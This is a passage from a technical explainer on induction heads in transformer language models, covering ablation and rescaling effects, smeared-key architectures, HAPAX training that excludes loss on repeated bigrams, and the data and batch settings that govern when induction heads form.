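Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads in their models with more than 16 layers that search for an earlier match but lower the score of the token that followed it. These heads could reduce the harm from wrong copies, such as "Dursley" after "Mrs". If so, the measured benefit of induction heads in a large model partly depends on these other heads, and reports of a removal share should state whether the ablation includes them.

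### Rescaling before the final prediction

A model can seem to repair itself without any other head or MLP layer changing. Before calculating scores for the next token, a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change in the right token's score as

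change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Here S and S′ are the sizes that the model divides by before and after the ablation. If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimate that, across several models, rescaling restored on average roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, although they treat this as a rough indication.

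Rescaling can affect the loss much less than it affects the right token's score, because it also raises the scores of competing tokens. Suppose the only serious competitor has a score of 14, and the ablated head contributed nothing to it. Without rescaling, removing the head cuts the right token's lead from 1.0 to 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.161 nats. With rescaling, the lead is 0.51 and the loss rises by 0.157 nats, which is only about 2% less, even though rescaling seems to hide most of the head's effect on the right token's score.

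Researchers can prevent rescaling in the ablated run by keeping the scaling factor from the original run. They can then compare the loss with that of an ordinary ablation to see how much of the change comes from rescaling.

### Telling a missing circuit from a damaged model

Any ablation can also put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that the model's behavior may then be poor evidence of how it normally works, and that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of being in such a state. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the final vector most, and suggest path patching as an alternative. Path patching replaces a head's output only along a chosen route through the network, such as from a previous-token head to an induction head.

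Mean ablation usually disrupts the model less, but the average has to come from suitable text. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their few-shot prompts. A head's average output on these lists of examples might be a poor substitute for its normal output in the middle of a novel. Yin and Steinhardt found similar effects on few-shot accuracy with zero ablation and with outputs from other heads, so that result doesn't seem to depend on the ablation method.

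Per-token losses also help distinguish a head's useful work from damage caused by the ablation method. In the example at the start of this section, tokens where the induction head had nothing to copy contributed 0.03 nats to the increase in average loss. If that contribution disappears under mean ablation while the other two slices still contribute 0.15 nats, the 0.03 nats probably came from removing the head's average output. If it persists under both mean and resample ablation, and ablating random heads from the same layer doesn't cause it, the head is probably doing something useful on those tokens besides exact copying.

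## Training models without the circuit or without a reason to form it

Retraining a model without a circuit can give a very different result from ablating the circuit, because a model that never forms it can use the same heads and weights for something else.

Suppose repeated tokens make up 10% of a text. A model trained without copying does 1.5 nats worse on them but 0.05 nats better on all other tokens, because the heads that would have copied are used for other things. Its average loss is higher by 0.10 × 1.5 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105 nats. This difference measures how much the model gains overall from being able to copy, but it understates the benefit on repeated tokens, which lowers the average loss by 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 nats.

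Stopping a circuit from forming is also hard. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) describe several failed attempts in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the revised and retitled version of their paper on excluding repeats from the training loss. They first added a penalty for prefix matching on random sequences, but the model kept copying in ordinary text. When they applied the penalty to the training text instead, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences because it had learned to read the information it needed from one position further along than usual.

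They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. With these resets, a model with 160 million parameters developed three times as many high-scoring heads as one trained without them. The model still learned to copy as long as copying helped predict the text. An experiment that blocks only the usual attention pattern could therefore give a retraining share near zero for a function that the model still performs. The more successful experiments changed what the architecture can do or which predictions training rewards.

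### Making the mechanism available to one layer

Olsson and colleagues made induction easier to learn by building the previous-token head's function into the architecture. They mixed ("smeared") each key with the one before it:

new k_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, A is at position 40, B at 41 and A again at 90. If s is 0.2, the key at position 41 is 80% A's key. If the query from position 90 scores 10 against A's key and 0 against any other, it scores 8 at position 41 and 2 at position 40. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so B gets about e^6, or 400, times as much weight as the first A. The head therefore copies B using one layer, which would otherwise take two.

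If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden rise in the score, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major mechanisms, part of the rise might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the first prediction, because in-context learning formed in one-layer models, where it hadn't before, and formed earlier in models with two or more layers.

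Learning to compose layers can't explain why a one-layer model's score rises, because the model has no layers to compose. This helps answer the objection that models may be learning composition in general when induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning.

A minimal mechanism isn't necessarily the main one in a model with room for others. Olsson and colleagues note that larger models may also use other mechanisms, and that the mechanism may change later in training. They rate the experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

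Smeared keys could also help with things other than induction, such as attending to every word that follows "the". To check, one could smear each key with the key from two positions back instead. This adds the same number of parameters, but a head that used these keys for matching would copy the token after B instead of B. If the score hardly rose, the benefit of ordinary smearing would probably come from induction.

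### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues instead kept the architecture and removed the incentive to form the circuit. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. For the HAPAX model, they left out the loss on the 13.2 billion tokens that completed a repeated bigram. The model still received those tokens as context.

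HAPAX decides whether a prediction counts toward the loss by looking at the correct next token, so it removes the reward for copying and also rewards the model for avoiding repeats. In the predictions that still count, the correct token is never one that has already followed the current token. For example, if a text has contained "of the", the loss after the next "of" counts only when the next word isn't "the", so the model does best by giving "the" no probability there.

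Copying declined in the HAPAX model. When the models saw 25 random tokens and then the same sequence without its last token, the HAPAX model's accuracy at supplying that token was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. With the stricter rule, which also excludes approximate repeats, accuracy was 89% lower. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had prefix-matching scores of at least 0.8, compared with one head in the HAPAX model.

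Some prefix matching remained. Among the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model, Şahin and colleagues found that six in the HAPAX model lowered the score of the token that copying would produce, compared with two in the ordinary model. We'd expect this if the model is learning to avoid repeats. To suppress "the" after a second "of", a head has to find what followed the earlier "of". An induction head does the same search but raises the token's score instead.

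Şahin and colleagues suggest the random starting weights as another source of the remaining prefix matching. They inserted the output of an early layer with previous-token heads, taken from the ordinary model at step 5,000, into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the HAPAX model's top three heads were among those whose scores rose. The starting weights may therefore influence which heads do the matching, but an increase this small doesn't explain why those heads become strong.

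The HAPAX model's validation loss at step 5,000 was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. Part of this 1.09-nat difference comes from losing predictions that don't require copying. For example, an ordinary model can predict "the" after "of" without copying anything, but the HAPAX model has learned to rule it out whenever "of the" has already appeared. Using the full difference as the numerator of a retraining share for induction heads would therefore be a mistake.

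### Tasks whose answers aren't in the context

Şahin and colleagues then tested whether learning from examples requires induction heads. They used 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the input. For instance, it might have to name the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Each prompt had five examples. In some tasks, the right answer often appears among the examples because there are few possible answers, so the researchers also ran a version that kept it out of them.

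| Mean accuracy | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Factual knowledge | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Rules about letters | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Classifying passages | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

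In the standard version, the HAPAX model was more accurate on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference. When the right answer was excluded from the examples, it was more accurate on 26 of 28.

The second version favours the HAPAX model, because the right answer is never a repeat and the model has learned to avoid repeats. This advantage can be large in sentiment classification, which usually has two labels. If none of the five examples has the right label, they must all have the other, so a model can answer correctly by choosing the label it hasn't seen. In a second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, excluding the right answer from the examples raised HAPAX accuracy on this task from 28.8% to 86.7% and lowered the ordinary model's from 61.9% to 20.6%. A model that was judging the sentiment of the text should score about the same in both versions.

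The first two rows of the table are better evidence. Excluding the right answer barely changes their results, presumably because the answers rarely recur. The HAPAX model is ahead on both, although both models have low accuracy on translation. Some of its lead may still come from not repeating an earlier example's answer. The results support the claim that these abilities can develop without strong induction heads, but not the claim that copying interferes with learning them.

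The ordinary model also gained the two abilities at different times. In two further training runs with different seeds, its in-context learning score peaked at step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens. Accuracy with the right answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000, after about 6.3 billion tokens, and then rose at about the same time as in the HAPAX models. The probability of the right answer can rise before accuracy does, but whatever raised the in-context learning score so quickly wasn't enough for these tasks.

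These models also show how ablation and retraining can lead to different conclusions. The HAPAX model reached similar accuracy to the ordinary model while depending less on previous-token heads. Disabling the two strongest of these heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, but the same kind of ablation did less damage to the HAPAX model. Ablating the ordinary model alone might have suggested that learning from examples requires these heads.

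### Does the sudden rise in the score come from copying?

In the two extra runs, the ordinary model's score peaked at 0.45 nats and then stayed near 0.42. The HAPAX model's score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning it predicted later tokens in the text less well than earlier ones. Copying could explain the ordinary model's rise, though perhaps not all of it.

But the HAPAX model's tendency to avoid repeats would lower its score even if copying contributed nothing to the score. Suppose this tendency adds 3 nats to the loss on each repeated token, and 15% of tokens are repeats at position 50 and 30% at position 500. It then adds 0.45 nats to the average loss at position 50 and 0.90 at position 500, which lowers the score by 0.45. The HAPAX model would then score near zero even if some other mechanism had produced the entire rise in the ordinary model's score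 and still worked in the HAPAX model.

The filtered score, which leaves out tokens that complete a repeated bigram, avoids this problem. It rises gradually in the ordinary model, but incorrect copying could have hidden a jump from another mechanism. The score also rises gradually in the HAPAX model, where that explanation is much less plausible because the model copies far less.

This makes it likely that the sudden rise in the ordinary score mainly reflects better predictions of repeated text. Copying is the best explanation for that improvement, because the ordinary model became able to repeat random sequences at about the time its loss dropped, and knowing a topic or a grammatical rule doesn't help predict random tokens. The filter alone doesn't show that copying accounts for all of the improvement, because it also removes any gains on repeats that came from another mechanism, such as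 one that uses an article's topic.

The HAPAX model's filtered score is slightly higher than the ordinary model's, though the difference isn't statistically significant. Its loss on these tokens is also lower at both positions. This doesn't have to mean that it uses context better. Training has in effect told it that the answer won't be a repeat, while the ordinary model has to allow for one. Researchers could give the ordinary model the same information by setting the probability of every repeat to zero and rescaling the rest:

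adjusted loss = −ln( p / (1 − R) )

Here p is the probability of the right token and R is the total probability of all tokens that would complete a repeated bigram. If p is 0.10 and R is 0.40, the correction lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.79 nats without any change to the model. If the correction removed the HAPAX model's advantage, there would be no advantage left to attribute to better use of context.

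### Separating the effects of the training change

HAPAX also counts only 28.5 billion of its 41.7 billion tokens towards the loss. Because the loss is an average over those tokens, each has about 1.46 times its usual weight.

Şahin and colleagues tested the effect of training on fewer tokens by excluding the same number of tokens from each context at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. Its validation loss was 2.70 nats, 0.03 above the ordinary model's. The decline in copying therefore came from which tokens they excluded, not how many. But they stopped this run about 2,000 steps after accuracy on abstractive tasks starts to rise, so it provides little evidence about the final results on those tasks.

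Random exclusion also leaves the mix of tokens unchanged, whereas HAPAX excludes many easy tokens, such as the "the" in "of the". A closer control would exclude new bigrams that are as common and as easy to predict as the repeated ones. Another would exclude only repeats of rare bigrams, so that the model could still learn "of the" normally.

Researchers could test whether the HAPAX model has used its spare capacity by comparing the two models' loss on tokens whose preceding token hasn't appeared before. There is nothing to copy at these positions and no exact repeat to avoid, so a lower loss for HAPAX there would have to come from freed capacity or from the extra weight on new text. One-layer models have no induction heads, so training them in the same two ways could help separate these explanations. If HAPAX lowers their loss at these positions by as much as it does in the original models,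 the extra weight is the more likely reason.

The reward for avoiding repeats is harder to remove. One option is to leave out the loss on a trigger slice, meaning every token whose preceding token has already appeared, so that the model would gain nothing from either copying or avoiding repeats. This excludes far more text, but excluding only the positions where copying would suggest a rare bigram would keep more of the training signal.

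### Which training data produce induction heads

The benefit of copying depends on how often there is something to copy and how often copying it would be right. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) varied these two factors separately in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They define frequency as the fraction of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, where A was followed by a different token B. They define reliability as how often B also follows the repeated A.

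They generated training text from the statistics of natural bigrams and trained 60 small models with different combinations of the two. The best head's prefix-matching score reached about 0.5 along the curve

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Copying has to be right about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens give the model something to copy, and about 89% of the time if 1% do.

Whether induction heads form depends more on how reliable repeats are than on how many there are. With a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, 3% of tokens complete a repeat, and no induction heads formed. They did form when the two values were swapped, which leaves the number of repeats the same. This also helps explain the HAPAX results. Among the tokens that count towards the HAPAX loss, reliability is zero, because the earlier continuation is never the right answer. Excluding tokens at random leaves reliability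 unchanged, and a model trained that way learned to copy almost as well as the ordinary one.

Repetition alone wasn't enough. In synthetic text where each token was drawn independently of the previous one, no head scored high on prefix matching even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, although other measures showed partial signs of induction. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in text that had both skewed word frequencies, as natural language does, and groups of words with similar uses.

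When the heads form depends mostly on the training settings. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, Aoyama and colleagues found that

updates before induction heads emerge ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size therefore makes induction heads form after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. The formula fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. It predicts that an ordinary model trained with the settings of the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX experiment starts to form induction heads after about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens.

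If model size doesn't affect when induction heads form, the joint rise of the heads and the score in models of many sizes supports the 75% argument less, because any other change with the same fixed timing would coincide with them in every model too. Varying the batch size would be a better test, because it changes when the heads form, and researchers could check whether the score's rise shifts with them. This test wouldn't be decisive either, since Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work in which batch size had a similar effect on when attention to grammatical structure emerges.

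Forming induction heads earlier doesn't always lead to a better model. In runs of 1 billion tokens with a fixed context length, models trained with larger batches formed the heads in fewer updates. The final validation loss fell as the batch size grew to 64 but rose beyond that, probably because large batches leave too few updates for the rest of training.

Researchers can also intervene on the circuit while it forms. The HAPAX project page (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues that held part of the computation fixed during training, a method called clamping, and identified three subcircuits that interact to drive the formation of induction heads. In a synthetic setting like that study's, a researcher can supply one part ready-made and see whether the sudden drop in loss comes earlier, which would mean that the lack of that part had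 been delaying the drop. Şahin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wang and Murfet, who sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter language model by changing the weight of selected tokens in training. Similar reweighting in larger models could produce versions that differ mainly in when they learn to copy, without the strong reward for avoiding repeats that complicates HAPAX.
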